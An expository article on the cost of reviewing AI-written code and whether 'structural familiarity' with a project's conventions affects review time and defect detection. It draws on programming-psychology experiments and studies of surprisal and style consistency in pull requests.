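# Structural familiarity and the cost of reviewing AI-written code

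## What code review costs and what makes a change familiar

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a change to a program and decides whether it goes in. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, describe the goal as finding defects or things to improve before the product ships, without running the software.

AI models are writing a growing share of code, but a person who has to approve it must still understand it first. This takes time, and reviewers miss some errors. One way to make the work easier might be to have models write code with structural familiarity, meaning that it follows the layout, names and way of splitting up a task that the reviewer already knows. This might make review faster, and it might also lead the reviewer to catch more or fewer errors, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

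The volume of AI-written code is already large. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's filing to go public, reports that the company's Claude models wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. It also reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that human review has become a new bottleneck at the company.

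Other sources report lower figures. Developers at more than 400 companies put the AI share of their code at 51.9% on average for the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), a newsletter from DX, which sells productivity measurement. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found declared AI involvement in only 5.32% of July's commits (recorded changes) to the most depended-on open-source packages. That count excludes any AI use that developers did not declare.

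### From pull request to decision

Most reviews now start with a pull request, a set of code changes that the author submits for review before it joins the main codebase. The author describes what changed and why. Reviewers open the request in a web tool and see a diff, which shows the lines added or removed in each file. They can comment on particular lines, and the author replies or edits the code.

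On the hosting platform GitHub, the reviewer then chooses to approve, request changes or only comment, according to GitHub's *pull request reviews*, and a project's administrators can require an approval before anything merges. Davila and Nunes group the outcomes across different tools into accept, reject and rework. After a rework decision, the author revises the code and a new round of review follows.

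In the code inspections that Michael Fagan formalized at IBM in 1976, a group went through the code line by line in long meetings. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a lighter process at Google, which handled more than 20,000 changes each workday. The changes were small, usually had one reviewer, and went through quick rounds of review. The early employee who introduced review at Google said in an interview for the paper that the main reason was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand.

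Under Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance*, reviewers check whether the pieces of the change interact sensibly, whether the code incorporates architectures and coding patterns, whether a function needs splitting, whether the change adds anything unnecessary, and whether the names are good. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves (2025) observed ten experienced reviewers through 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers worked opportunistically rather than following a list in order, but they typically built up some context before inspecting the code.

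### Understanding as the main difficulty

In a Microsoft study, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) examined what people expect from code review and whether they get it. They watched and interviewed 17 developers as they reviewed, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, the resulting paper, made the term "modern code review" popular.

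Finding defects was the top reason for code review for 44% of the programmers, and "code improvement" (readability, consistency, removal of dead code) was the top reason for 39%. But 29% of the review comments were about improvements and only 14% were about defects. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and only six raised high-level problems.

Later work points the same way, though the counting method differs. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that 75% of the defects reviewers detect concern maintainability, meaning they make future development harder without breaking anything today. Bacchelli and Bird would classify many of these as improvements. Improvements make up about two thirds of their two categories combined, which is fairly close to 75%.

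*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents, AI assistants that read a repository, edit files and run tools on their own, make human review obsolete. It cites the Microsoft comments and a second study at the same company, by Czerwonka and colleagues, in which reviews did not catch deep errors of logic. Automated reviewers do catch bugs that people miss. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and missed the other two thirds.

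Bacchelli and Bird offer another explanation for the shortage of comments about serious defects, which is that reviewers often do not understand the change well enough to make them. Understanding emerged as the interviewees' main challenge, although nobody had asked about it, and it was also behind their complaints about time. One tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time." In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the review goal that requires the most understanding, well above improving code. Reviewers who lack that understanding comment on surface issues instead. A senior developer recalled reviews in which someone "commented on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues."

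Two of the survey questions are closely related to structural familiarity. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. These answers are opinions rather than measurements, and they concern knowledge of particular files. A reviewer can know a file well and still find strange code in it, or open a file for the first time and find it organized as she would expect from the rest of the project.

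Other evidence on familiarity with files is mixed. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) reports that developers on Mozilla's core project also blamed superficial reviews on a lack of familiarity with the codebase. But it also cites ratings of how useful review comments were, in which the reviewer's general coding experience mattered most. Having written or reviewed the file before had no significant association with usefulness. Because the ratings measure the usefulness of comments rather than defects found, they don't refute the Microsoft programmers' impression, but they are a reason not to treat it as settled.

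The sources agree more about the role of understanding. Baum and Schneider, in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, interviewed 24 software professionals at 19 companies and examined earlier experiments. They consider it well established that understanding the code is the most important part of reviewing it, and that results depend heavily on how well the reviewer fits the code.

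### Review cost, detection rate and false alarms

Review cost is the time and effort a reviewer spends on a change. It excludes the consequences of missed errors, because those come later and often affect someone else. The ten developers in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) spent four hours a week on review on average, but one spent 45 minutes and another spent between five and ten hours.

The detection rate is the share of the real defects in a change that the reviewer finds. If a change contains four defects and the reviewer finds three, the rate is 75%. Calculating the rate requires knowing about all four, so researchers plant defects in experiments. In an ordinary project nobody has the full list. Bacchelli and Bird's 14% is the share of comments that concerned defects. It isn't a detection rate, because it doesn't account for defects that nobody commented on.

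A false alarm is a report of a defect that does not exist. The author then has to explain why the code is correct or, worse, "fixes" code that had no defect.

A faster review is easy to get. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a review cost near zero and a detection rate of exactly zero. To compare two ways of writing the same change, let R be the review cost, N the expected number of real defects, d the detection rate and c the average cost of a defect that gets through. The expected total is then

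R + N(1 − d)c

plus whatever time goes on false alarms. Take some invented numbers: half a defect per change on average, and 300 minutes to repair each one that escapes. A 30-minute review that finds 60% of defects costs 30 + 60 = 90 minutes in all. Suppose a more familiar style brings the review down to 20 minutes but the detection rate down to 50%. The total is now 20 + 75 = 95 minutes, and the quicker review was the worse one. Had the detection rate held at 60%, the whole ten minutes would have been a gain. With a security hole in place of an ordinary bug, c is so large that review time hardly matters.

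Baum and Schneider cite studies in which reviews became much less effective once the number of lines checked per hour left an optimal range, and others in which reviewers' concentration faded after some time. *Does Order Matter?* notes that attention drops in the later parts of long changes. Larger pull requests are also associated with less effective review, and pull requests are getting longer. At the companies in DX's data, the median grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. Still, the best pace may well be faster for code that follows a known pattern. If so, reviewers could read familiar code quickly without being careless.

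An experiment that records only one of these quantities cannot show which way of writing code is better. Spadini and colleagues tested whether existing comments influence a reviewer, and recorded the bugs that 85 participants identified. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professionals carried out 72 reviews, with and without an automatically generated review to start from. The experiment recorded bugs found, time taken and the reviewer's confidence as separate outcomes. Confidence should be recorded separately because a reviewer can feel surer of a change without having found more of its problems.

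### Structural familiarity

Structural familiarity is how closely a piece of code matches the architecture, decomposition and naming that a particular reviewer already knows. Architecture is how a program is divided into large parts and which parts may call which. Decomposition is the smaller-scale division into functions and modules. Naming is the choice of names for functions, variables and files.

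Suppose a billing program has three layers. Routes answer requests from the web, services hold the business rules, and stores are the only code that talks to the database. The team wants a page that lists overdue invoices. One version of the change adds a small function to each layer:

```python
# invoice_store.py
def find_unpaid_due_before(self, date):
    return self.db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE paid = 0 AND due_date < ?", date)

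# invoice_service.py
def list_overdue(self):
    return self.store.find_unpaid_due_before(self.clock.today())

# invoice_routes.py
def get_overdue_invoices(request):
    return to_json(invoice_service.list_overdue())
```

The other version does everything in one place:

```python
# invoice_routes.py
def fetch_late_bills(req):
    cutoff = clock.today()
    rows = db.query(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE paid = 0 AND due_date < ?", cutoff)
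    return to_json(rows)
```

Both versions send the same query to the same database and return the same list, so they pass the same tests. Passing does not guarantee acceptance, because maintainers reject some AI-written changes that pass every test. If the author had typed "<=" instead of "<", both versions would contain the same defect, counting an invoice due today as overdue. A reviewer who insisted that invoices due today belong on the list would be raising a false alarm.

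Someone who maintains this program will find few surprises in the first version. She knows where the queries are kept, looks at the one line that matters, and checks that the other two functions pass the result along. With the second version, she also has to work out whether "bills" are the same as invoices, and whether the service layer normally does something that this function skips, such as hiding closed accounts. It doesn't, but she has to look at the service layer to find that out.

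The second version is also shorter, and a programmer who had never seen the project would probably understand it sooner. Readability, meaning how easily readers in general follow the code, can therefore differ from structural familiarity, which depends on what a particular reader has seen before.

Formatting is separate from structure. An automatic formatter can quickly give both versions the project's indentation and line breaks, but one will still have three layers and the other one function. Studies do not always distinguish formatting from structure. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees mentioned formatting and naming together when they described checking for team conventions. A convention here is any regular way of doing things in a codebase, written down or not.

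Knowing the author is also different from structural familiarity. A reviewer who trusts a colleague's database code but not her date handling may read the two differently, however the code looks. The same applies to a model whose habits the reviewer has learned. In experiments by Porter and colleagues, which Baum and Schneider cite, the number of defects found varied with the reviewer, the author and the piece of code, and together these explained far more of the variation than how the team organised the review. A fair test of structural familiarity would have to keep the author constant or hidden.

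Structural familiarity can't be judged from the code alone, because it is a relation between the code and a reader. A contractor who started on Monday, and whose last employer wrote every page as a single function, would find the second version familiar and have to puzzle out the three layers. Experienced programmers also carry stock fragments of code from one project to the next, which psychologists of programming call programming plans, so even a newcomer already knows some patterns. A project's conventions are a good guess at what its reviewers know, and a better one for a team that has worked together for years than for one that formed last month. Familiarity also comes in degrees. A change could keep all three layers and still call invoices "bills" throughout.

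## How experienced programmers recognise patterns in code

The maintainer in the billing example could skim most of the three-layer change because she had seen code like it before. Psychologists of programming have studied this skill since the 1970s, mostly by comparing experienced programmers with beginners. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts draw on two kinds of knowledge. The first is a stock of programming plans, which are standard fragments for common jobs such as keeping a running total. The second is "rules of programming discourse", the conventions for combining plans into a program, such as the rule that a variable's name should reflect what the variable does.

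The idea comes from research on how people understand stories. Someone who reads that a woman sat down in a restaurant and later paid the bill will assume that she ate, even if the story doesn't say so. Psychologists explain that the reader fills the gap using a schema, a stored outline of what usually happens. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, likens programming plans to schemas, but warns that schemas can explain so many kinds of behaviour that the concept may become too vague to predict anything.

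### From a cue to a plan

A counter is one of the simplest plans. Détienne, in *Expert Programming Knowledge*, a chapter from 1990, sets it out as a frame with slots, each of which has a usual content:

| Slot | Usual content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Counts how often something happens |
| Type | Integer |
| Starting value | `Counter := 0` |
| Update | `Counter := Counter + 1` |
| Context | A loop |

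The notation is Pascal, the language of most of these experiments, in which ":=" gives a variable a value.

Recognition starts from what the psychologist Ruven Brooks called a beacon, a visible detail in the code or its documentation that typically indicates a particular operation or structure. For example, when a reader sees the declaration of an integer named `I`, she thinks of the counter plan, because programmers often give counters that name. She fills the plan's name slot with `I` and the slots she has no information about yet with their usual content. She then expects a loop further down containing the line `I := I + 1`. When she gets there, she only has to confirm that the line is what she expected, not work out what it is for.

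Détienne observed these inferences by showing experienced programmers Pascal programs one instruction at a time. After each instruction, they said what they inferred from it and what they expected from the rest of the program. She sorted their remarks into 269 rules of the form "if this cue, then that plan", which were instances of 47 general ones. An integer called `I` led readers to expect a loop, and the line `I := 1` led them to expect an increment. Small plans also triggered larger ones. A counter followed by a loop that runs while two values differ suggested a linear search, which checks a list item by item until it finds a match. Readers who recognised the search could then predict how the counter would change.

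This procedure asks people for predictions, so it cannot show how many they make when they read at their own pace. Memory errors are stronger evidence. Détienne also had experts debug a program and then write it out from memory. Some recalled a counter named `J` as `I`. One changed a "repeat" loop into a "while" loop, which most readers had expected at that point. Another, recalling a stock-management program, added a subprogram for creating records, which the original did not have. The last two are single cases, but all three fit the idea that readers remember the plan and forget the exact words.

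Détienne found that when experts debugged a passage with no informative name, familiar structure or documentation, they ran the code in their heads, tracking the variables' values until they understood its purpose. She also cites Widowski and Eyferth, who found that experts relied largely on their expectations to read ordinary programs, but worked up from the individual lines more when a program was unusual.

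### Plan-like and unplan-like programs

If experts depend on plans, they should lose much of their advantage when code breaks those plans. Soloway and Ehrlich tested this with pairs of short Pascal programs. Both programs in a pair ran, and in most pairs they computed the same values. The plan-like version followed the usual conventions, while the unplan-like version broke a discourse rule or combined plans in an unusual way.

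Davies reproduces several of the programs. One reads in convicts' sentences and caps them at 99. The plan-like version does this with an IF, while the unplan-like version uses a WHILE loop whose body can never run more than once. In another pair, the unplan-like version sets a variable to zero just before a loop that immediately overwrites it. A third program has a variable called `LeastLetter` that ends up holding the letter that comes latest in the alphabet.

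Novice and advanced programmers saw these programs with a line missing and, without being told what the program was for, filled in the line they thought best completed the code. Overall, the advanced programmers got 61% of the lines right and the novices 48%. Participants as a whole did better on the plan-like programs, but the advanced programmers' accuracy fell more when the plans were broken. They did clearly better than the novices on the plan-like versions, but no better than them on the unplan-like ones. On the unplan-like versions, the advanced programmers also tended to fill in the line that fit the usual plan, and reviewers could miss errors in the same way.

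The larger drop for experts is the most informative result, because the two groups should have lost about the same amount if the odd versions had simply been harder for everyone. The second experiment included only experts, who saw each program three times and wrote down as much of it as they could remember. Soloway and Ehrlich predicted that the experts would recall the lines that made a program plan-like sooner than the lines that made it unplan-like. They report that both experiments supported their hypothesis.

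Scores like these say little about review cost, but an earlier experiment measured time as well. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, gave programmers with at least two semesters of experience one of two programs for averaging a series of numbers. The user types 99999 to mark the end of the series, and the program must keep this marker out of the average. Slightly simplified, the more plan-like version was:

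```pascal
Sum := 0;
{ missing line }
REPEAT
  Read(Num);
  IF Num <> 99999 THEN
  BEGIN
    Sum := Sum + Num;
    Count := Count + 1
  END
UNTIL Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count;
```

The less plan-like version has no IF. It adds the end marker to the total along with everything else, and cancels it out by starting from a strange value:

```pascal
Sum := -99999;
{ missing line }
REPEAT
  Read(Num);
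  Sum := Sum + Num;
  Count := Count + 1
UNTIL Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count;
```

The missing line is `Count := 0` in the first program and `Count := -1` in the second, where the counter starts one lower to offset the end marker. Of the 47 people who read the first program, 37 got the line right, compared with 3 of the 44 who read the second.

Correct answers took an average of 2.26 minutes for the plan-like program and 3.98 for the other, though the second average comes from only three people. The 41 people who got the second program wrong took 2.42 minutes, hardly longer than those who answered correctly on the first. If reviewers behave the same way, measuring only review time will miss much of the effect of unfamiliar code, because most of them will make mistakes without slowing down much.

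Length did not predict difficulty in this experiment. The second program has fewer lines and less nesting, and it scores as easier on two standard measures of complexity, including Maurice Halstead's. But it is also a worse program, because to fill the gap a reader has to notice that the loop counts the end marker and work out how to compensate. The plan-like version does not require this step. The experiment therefore compares ordinary code with a trick that few programmers would defend. A more direct test of structural familiarity would compare two sensible designs, only one of which the reader already knows.

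### Reading upward from the syntax

Other researchers thought that readers start from control flow, the order in which a program's statements run. In this view, a reader first identifies the sequences, branches and loops, then joins them into larger units, and works out the program's purpose last. In the counter example, she would see a loop that adds one to a variable each time round, then conclude that the program is counting something.

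In *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) describe programmers reading code from the bottom up. A programmer uses her knowledge of the language to recognise what a few statements do together, treats them as one chunk, and combines chunks into bigger ones until she understands the whole program. The model came partly from a memory experiment in which 79 people, from nonprogrammers to experienced professionals, studied two listings of about 20 FORTRAN statements each and wrote down what they could remember. One listing was a working program and the other had its lines shuffled.

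The nonprogrammers recalled the working program and the shuffled one about equally badly. Professionals recalled the working program very well and the shuffled one poorly, so scrambling the lines removed the benefit of their experience. Their mistakes on the working program tended to preserve its meaning. They swapped the order of statements or replaced one variable name with another throughout, much as Détienne's programmers wrote `I` for `J`.

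Détienne rightly counts this result as evidence that experts hold organised knowledge about programs. But it doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because shuffling the lines destroys loops and branches as thoroughly as it destroys plans. Also, no one would submit a shuffled program for review, whereas Soloway and Ehrlich's unplan-like programs did at least run.

*Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) provides the main evidence for the control-flow account. Pennington tested 80 professional programmers on short programs. They answered questions about control flow faster and more accurately than questions about what the program was for or how data moved through it. In a recognition test, they recognised a line faster just after seeing another line from the same control structure than just after seeing one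 that served the same function.

A sample program in Pennington's paper shows how the two groupings differ. The program calculates average order sizes for a list of clients. It begins by setting a client count and an order total to zero on neighbouring lines, and later, inside a loop, it adds one to the client count. Control flow groups the two opening lines because they run one after the other. A counter plan groups the line that sets the client count to zero with the line in the loop, because both are part of counting clients. Pennington's results suggest that readers first group lines by control flow.

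In a second study, 40 professionals read a longer program and then modified it. After the first reading, they again knew most about control flow. After the modification, they knew more about functions and data, and less about control flow. Pennington suggests that the programmer's task may change which relations dominate. But the programmers had also spent more time with the code by then, and Détienne points out in *What model(s) for program understanding?* that the design cannot separate the effects of the task and the extra time.

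Results also varied by language. COBOL programmers answered questions about data flow better than FORTRAN programmers did, but found control flow harder to infer. Détienne concludes that the accounts are compatible, since a loop can itself be a schema, and that what readers rely on depends on the language, the task and their experience. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Experts clearly use plans when the code allows it and other methods when it does not.

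Plans also have limits as an aid to understanding code. Détienne cites a study by Rist in which experts divided programs almost entirely by plan, but did so less when the programs were complex. Letovsky and Soloway found that a program is hard to understand when the parts of one plan lie far apart. Diffs could make this worse. If a change edits the line that updates a counter but not the line that sets its starting value, the reviewer may see only half of the plan.

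### Reviewers at work

Participants in these experiments filled in blanks, answered questions or recited code from memory. In the study of ten experienced reviewers and 25 real changes, Wurzel Gonçalves instead watched people review code. Each reviewer joined a video call of about an hour and thought aloud while reviewing at least one short and one long change, then explained their choices in an interview. Most had been recommended as great reviewers. The changes ranged from two lines to more than 34,000, though a generated file accounted for much of the largest one.

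To analyse the recordings, she used a model of code comprehension that Stanley Letovsky published in 1987. In this model, a programmer combines existing knowledge with information from the code and its documentation to build a mental model of the program. The mental model has one layer for the goals, one for the implementation, and one linking each goal to the code that serves it. Reviewers built these links both by guessing the implementation from the goal and by reading a piece of code and then deciding what it was for.

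In one of the reviews, the reviewer knew from the pull request's title that it added a counter for "lazy loads", meaning data that a program fetches only when needed. Before reading the code, the reviewer correctly guessed that it would count the loads for each request and write the number to a log. The title had served as a beacon, so the reviewer could read the code to check the guess.

The way reviewers read a change depended largely on its size. They read small changes from top to bottom, the largest of which had 176 changed lines in six files. With larger changes, they more often chose an order based on difficulty. Some read the easy parts first to save their effort for the rest, and others started at the core of the change and followed the data and execution from there. Reviewers also split changes into chunks, such as single commits, files, or functional areas like tests. Because reading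 in chunks can make it harder to keep an overview, they finished two reviews by reading the whole change straight through.

Reviewers also limited how much they tried to understand. Some reviews covered the entire change in depth, while others covered only certain sections or questions, such as whether the overall logic made sense. In the shallowest reviews, people relied on passing tests or a colleague's expertise. One reviewer said he trusted the automated tests for a really big pull request.

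The reviewers listed established patterns among the kinds of code that are easy to review, along with generated files, documentation and small renamings. By "easy" they meant that they felt little need to invest effort, which is slightly different from understanding the code quickly. A reviewer may spend less time on a familiar pattern because she has understood it, or because she assumes it is fine.

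Reviewers also compared the change with versions they had imagined, including the solution they expected and the one they considered ideal. The decision was easy when the change matched what they expected. One reviewer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see," and approved it. Falling short of the ideal mattered less. Another reviewer was willing to accept a solution he did not think was better, because it solved the problem without creating work for later.

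The technical lead who checks every change to her project moved through the code quickly, which she attributed to knowing the codebase so well. She said a completely new kind of change could take her as long as an hour. Her account is the study's most direct support for a link between familiarity and review time, but it is one person's estimate. Wurzel Gonçalves did not compare familiar with unfamiliar versions of a change or count missed defects. Reviewers' expectations also came from sources other than the structure of the code. Five of the ten reviewers stressed how much it helps to agree on a solution with the author beforehand, after which even an unusual design may hold few surprises.

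### What to expect for review time

If reviewers recognise plans, they should review familiar code faster, because checking a line against an expectation takes less work than working out its purpose. The gain should be larger for people who know more of the plans the code uses, and close to zero for people who know none, like the contractor faced with the billing program's three layers.

That prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The plans in the Pascal experiments were general, the kind programmers learn from courses and textbooks and can use in almost any project, whereas those three layers are local knowledge. The reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves observed did hold mental models of their own systems, including the coding patterns in them, and used these models to spot inconsistencies. Local patterns may plausibly work like general plans, but none of these experiments tested this.

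Some unfamiliar features of code should take almost no extra effort to read. In another experiment that Shneiderman and Mayer describe, 24 beginners understood short FORTRAN programs better with one form of the IF statement than with an older, more awkward form, while 24 advanced programmers did equally well with both. Such differences in notation presumably matter much less to an experienced reviewer than a plan she cannot recognise. So a measure such as surprisal, which scores how improbable each piece of code is according to a language model, does not necessarily match the reviewer's effort.

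Programmers who recognise a plan still need to trace what the code does. Détienne and Soloway found that experts used concrete values to work through programs that computed averages, whether or not the programs were plan-like. The experts seemed to know from experience that a counter inside a loop can interact with the rest of the program in unforeseen ways. In a study by Littman and colleagues, some experienced programmers traced how the parts of a program affected one another before they modified it. Détienne calls this the most effective strategy because it keeps programmers from introducing errors. A careful reviewer would have to spend time tracing familiar code too, and would still have to read the description, follow the discussion and sometimes run the program.

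Most of the evidence concerns comprehension, and people read differently for different purposes. In her survey of earlier studies, Détienne found that programmers reading code to document it kept close to the text and its control structure, while those reading to modify it looked only at the parts they believed relevant. She did not cover review. Wurzel Gonçalves cites a brain-imaging study by Floyd and colleagues to support the view that review draws more on decision-making and analysis than comprehension alone does. A reviewer has to allow for a mistake in any line, whereas someone filling in a blank can assume that the rest of the program is correct.

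## Measuring how far a change departs from project conventions

Wurzel Gonçalves could ask her ten reviewers whether a change looked the way they expected. That isn't possible for the tens of thousands of pull requests in an open-source archive, so large studies use scores that a program computes from the code.

Researchers have used two main kinds of score. The first is high when a language model, which gives each piece of text a probability based on the text before it, finds the new code improbable. The second counts how many rules from a style list the code follows differently before and after the change. Both scores compare code with other code and don't depend on who is reading it, so they can only approximate structural familiarity.

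### Surprisal

A language model processes code as a sequence of tokens, which are words, symbols or parts of words. The surprisal of a token is

−log₂ p(token | context)

where the context is the code before the token, and p is the probability that the model gives the token in that context. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 costs 6 bits. Every halving of the probability adds one bit.

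Suppose a developer adds four tokens to the billing program, and the model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64. Their surprisals are 1, 1, 2 and 6 bits, which makes 10 bits in total and 2.5 on average. The average over a whole change, called its cross-entropy, is a common score for how unusual the change is. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the token's probability, so the token with a probability of 1/64 has a perplexity of 64.

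An average can hide a single strange token. If the developer adds 36 more tokens at 1 bit each, the average falls from 2.5 bits to 1.15, but the reviewer still has to make sense of the strange token.

Average surprisal per token also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose the name `cutoff` has a total surprisal of 12 bits. If the model treats the name as one token, the average is 12 bits per token, but if it splits the name into `cut` and `off`, the average is 6. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, reduce this problem by using bits per byte, which is the total surprisal of a stretch of code divided by its length in bytes. `cutoff` is six bytes long, so it scores 2 bits per byte either way.

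Surprisal also depends on the code the model was trained on. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) rewrote Java expressions without changing their meaning, for example turning `a * b` into `b * a`. Their general model was trained on about 118 million tokens from popular Java projects and predicted each token from the previous five. It gave the original order about 1.7 times the probability of the swapped order, a difference of 0.75 bits. When they added a cache, which also draws on patterns in the surrounding code, the original became about eight times as probable, a difference of 3 bits. This suggests that programmers have local habits even in how they order a multiplication. In Python, where they tried only swapping the two sides of a comparison, the cache did not help. They suggest that Python programmers may share a culture across projects.

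A model trained only on the billing program would therefore measure distance from that program, which is closer to structural familiarity than distance from Java or Python in general. But it would still only approximate what a given reviewer expects. The training code includes files that nobody now on the team has opened. A change would also get the same score whether the reviewer was the maintainer, who knows the three layers, or the contractor who started on Monday, who doesn't. Training the model on the files that a particular reviewer has written or reviewed would come closer, but it would miss what she learned in earlier jobs.

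Surprisal can also be a misleading measure of structure. A database query in the routes file violates the billing program's architecture, but a model that predicts each token from only the previous five has no information about which file the query is in. And when a team adds refunds to a program that has only handled invoices, the new names will be improbable even if the change follows every convention.

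### A checklist of style rules

Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, used 37 Java rules from the Google and Oracle style guides. For example, the rules limit lines to 100 characters, forbid tabs, and require method names to start with a lowercase letter and capitalize each later word, as in `getName`. They ran a style checker on each file that a pull request modified, before and after the change, and recorded which rules each version broke.

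The score doesn't depend on whether the code follows a rule, only on whether the change alters that. For the rule against tabs, there are four possibilities:

| File has tabs before the change | File has tabs after it | Points for inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 |

A pull request gets a point for a rule if at least one of its files does, so its total is between 0 and 37. Tab-indented code gets no point in a project that always uses tabs, because Zou and colleagues wanted to measure distance from the existing code rather than from an ideal style.

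Scoring each rule as yes or no produces some odd results. A developer who removes the last tab in a file gets a point for inconsistency, while one who adds 500 tab-indented lines to a file with a single stray tab does not. Zou and colleagues mention a similar problem with long lines. If a project allows 140 characters and a contributor writes lines of 200, the change counts as consistent because the old and new code both have lines over 100 characters. The score also leaves out new files because they have no earlier version to compare with, but a developer who splits up a task in an unusual way will often do so in new files.

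The list also covers very little of structural familiarity. The "structure" rules in Zou and colleagues' list cover import statements, blank lines and having one main class per file. Their naming rules check capitalization, not word choice, so `getOverdueInvoices` and `fetchLateBills` would both pass. No rule covers which parts of a program may call which others, or how to divide a task into functions, so both versions of the billing change could score 0.

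Zou and colleagues considered comparing each pull request with a maintainer's style, which would have been much closer to measuring structural familiarity. They decided against it because they saw no way to identify a maintainer's style, even from the maintainer's own merged pull requests.

### Acceptance and closing time

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used language models to compare contributions to popular open-source projects with the code already there. Code in rejected changes was less similar to the project than code in accepted changes. The difference was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was large. Less similar changes were also more likely to be reviewed thoroughly. This is consistent with unfamiliar code taking more effort to review, but reviewers may also have looked more closely because they suspected a defect, since a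 wrong operator can be as improbable under a language model as an unusual name.

Zou and colleagues applied their checklist to 50,092 pull requests in 117 Java projects on GitHub, all closed before January 2016. Maintainers had merged 41,090 of them. Most of the pull requests followed the existing style closely. Half were inconsistent on at most one rule, and the highest score was 28. Line length was the most common inconsistency, found in almost 30% of pull requests.

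Having a written style policy seems to have made little difference. Of the 20 projects with the largest shares of fully consistent pull requests, 17 had a stated style requirement or a style-checking tool, but so did 73 of the other 97.

To see whether inconsistency predicts the outcome of a review, Zou and colleagues built statistical models with eight other factors, including the number of files changed, the number of open pull requests in the project, and how many of the author's earlier pull requests the project had merged. They then compared how much of the variation in outcomes the models explained with and without the style score:

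| Outcome | Explained without style | Explained with style | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged or not | 29.1% | 31.2% | 3.11% |
| Time until closing | 19.0% | 22.8% | 4.82% |

Pull requests with more inconsistencies were less likely to get merged and took longer to close, but both effects were small. The effect size is Cohen's f², the gain in explained variation divided by the variation that the full model leaves unexplained. For merging, this is (0.312 − 0.291) / (1 − 0.312), or about 3%. By convention, an effect is small from 2%, medium from 15% and large from 35%.

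The effect on merging may be even smaller. The percentages in the table include variation due to differences between projects, which the paper's own definition of effect size excludes. Without that variation, the models explain 15.5% and 16.8% of the variation in merging, and the effect size falls to about 1.6%, below the threshold for a small effect. The effect size for closing time falls only to about 4%.

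The coefficients in the merging model imply that an average pull request has about an 88% chance of acceptance. On the common scale that the model uses for its factors, a one-step increase in inconsistency lowers this to about 85%, while a one-step increase in the author's record of merged pull requests raises it to about 95%. The author's history therefore predicts the decision much better than the style of the code does.

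Closing time runs from the submission of a pull request to the final decision. It includes nights, weekends, time in the queue and the author's revisions, so it doesn't measure how much work the review took. A reviewer may spend one minute asking for shorter lines, but if the author makes the change the next morning, the pull request stays open for most of a day. In this data, half of the pull requests closed within about 16 hours.

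Zou and colleagues examined each rule separately and found that only tabs and line length had even a small effect on merging. Only line length and missing documentation comments had even a small effect on closing time. No naming rule had an effect on merging that reached 1%. An automatic formatter can fix tabs and most long lines, so the rules that mattered most have little to do with structure.

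### Unfamiliar style or weaker code

Some of these correlations probably come from reviewers reacting to style. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) reports that about a third of code reviews contain feedback about following conventions. Zou and colleagues quote a reviewer who asked a contributor not to use single-letter variable names: "Looking at code I have no clue what n means." The unfamiliar name clearly made that code harder to understand.

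But the size of the change could explain part of the effect. Inconsistency correlated with both the number of files changed (0.74) and the average commit size (0.68). A developer who edits 20 files has many more chances to break a rule than one who edits two, and the larger change is also harder to review. Zou and colleagues handled this overlap by removing from both size measures everything that inconsistency could predict, and they left the inconsistency score unadjusted. Their analysis therefore attributes any effect that size and inconsistency share to inconsistency. If they had adjusted the inconsistency score for size instead, its effect might have been much smaller.

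The author's experience is harder to control for. Suppose a newcomer submits the single-function version of the overdue-invoices page and forgets that the program must hide closed accounts. The maintainer rejects the change because it would show the wrong invoices. The newcomer's inexperience with the project caused both the unfamiliar structure and the bug, but a researcher who has only the code and the decision may conclude that the structure caused the rejection.

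This is plausible because experience is associated with both conformity and acceptance. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that more experienced contributors write code that conforms more closely to the project. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (Legay, 2018) found that in three large GitHub projects, people who kept contributing had higher acceptance rates, and rejections led to fewer later contributions. If people tend to leave after rejections, those who remain will be the ones who write acceptable code, and they will also have had more time to learn the conventions. Maintainers may also trust them more.

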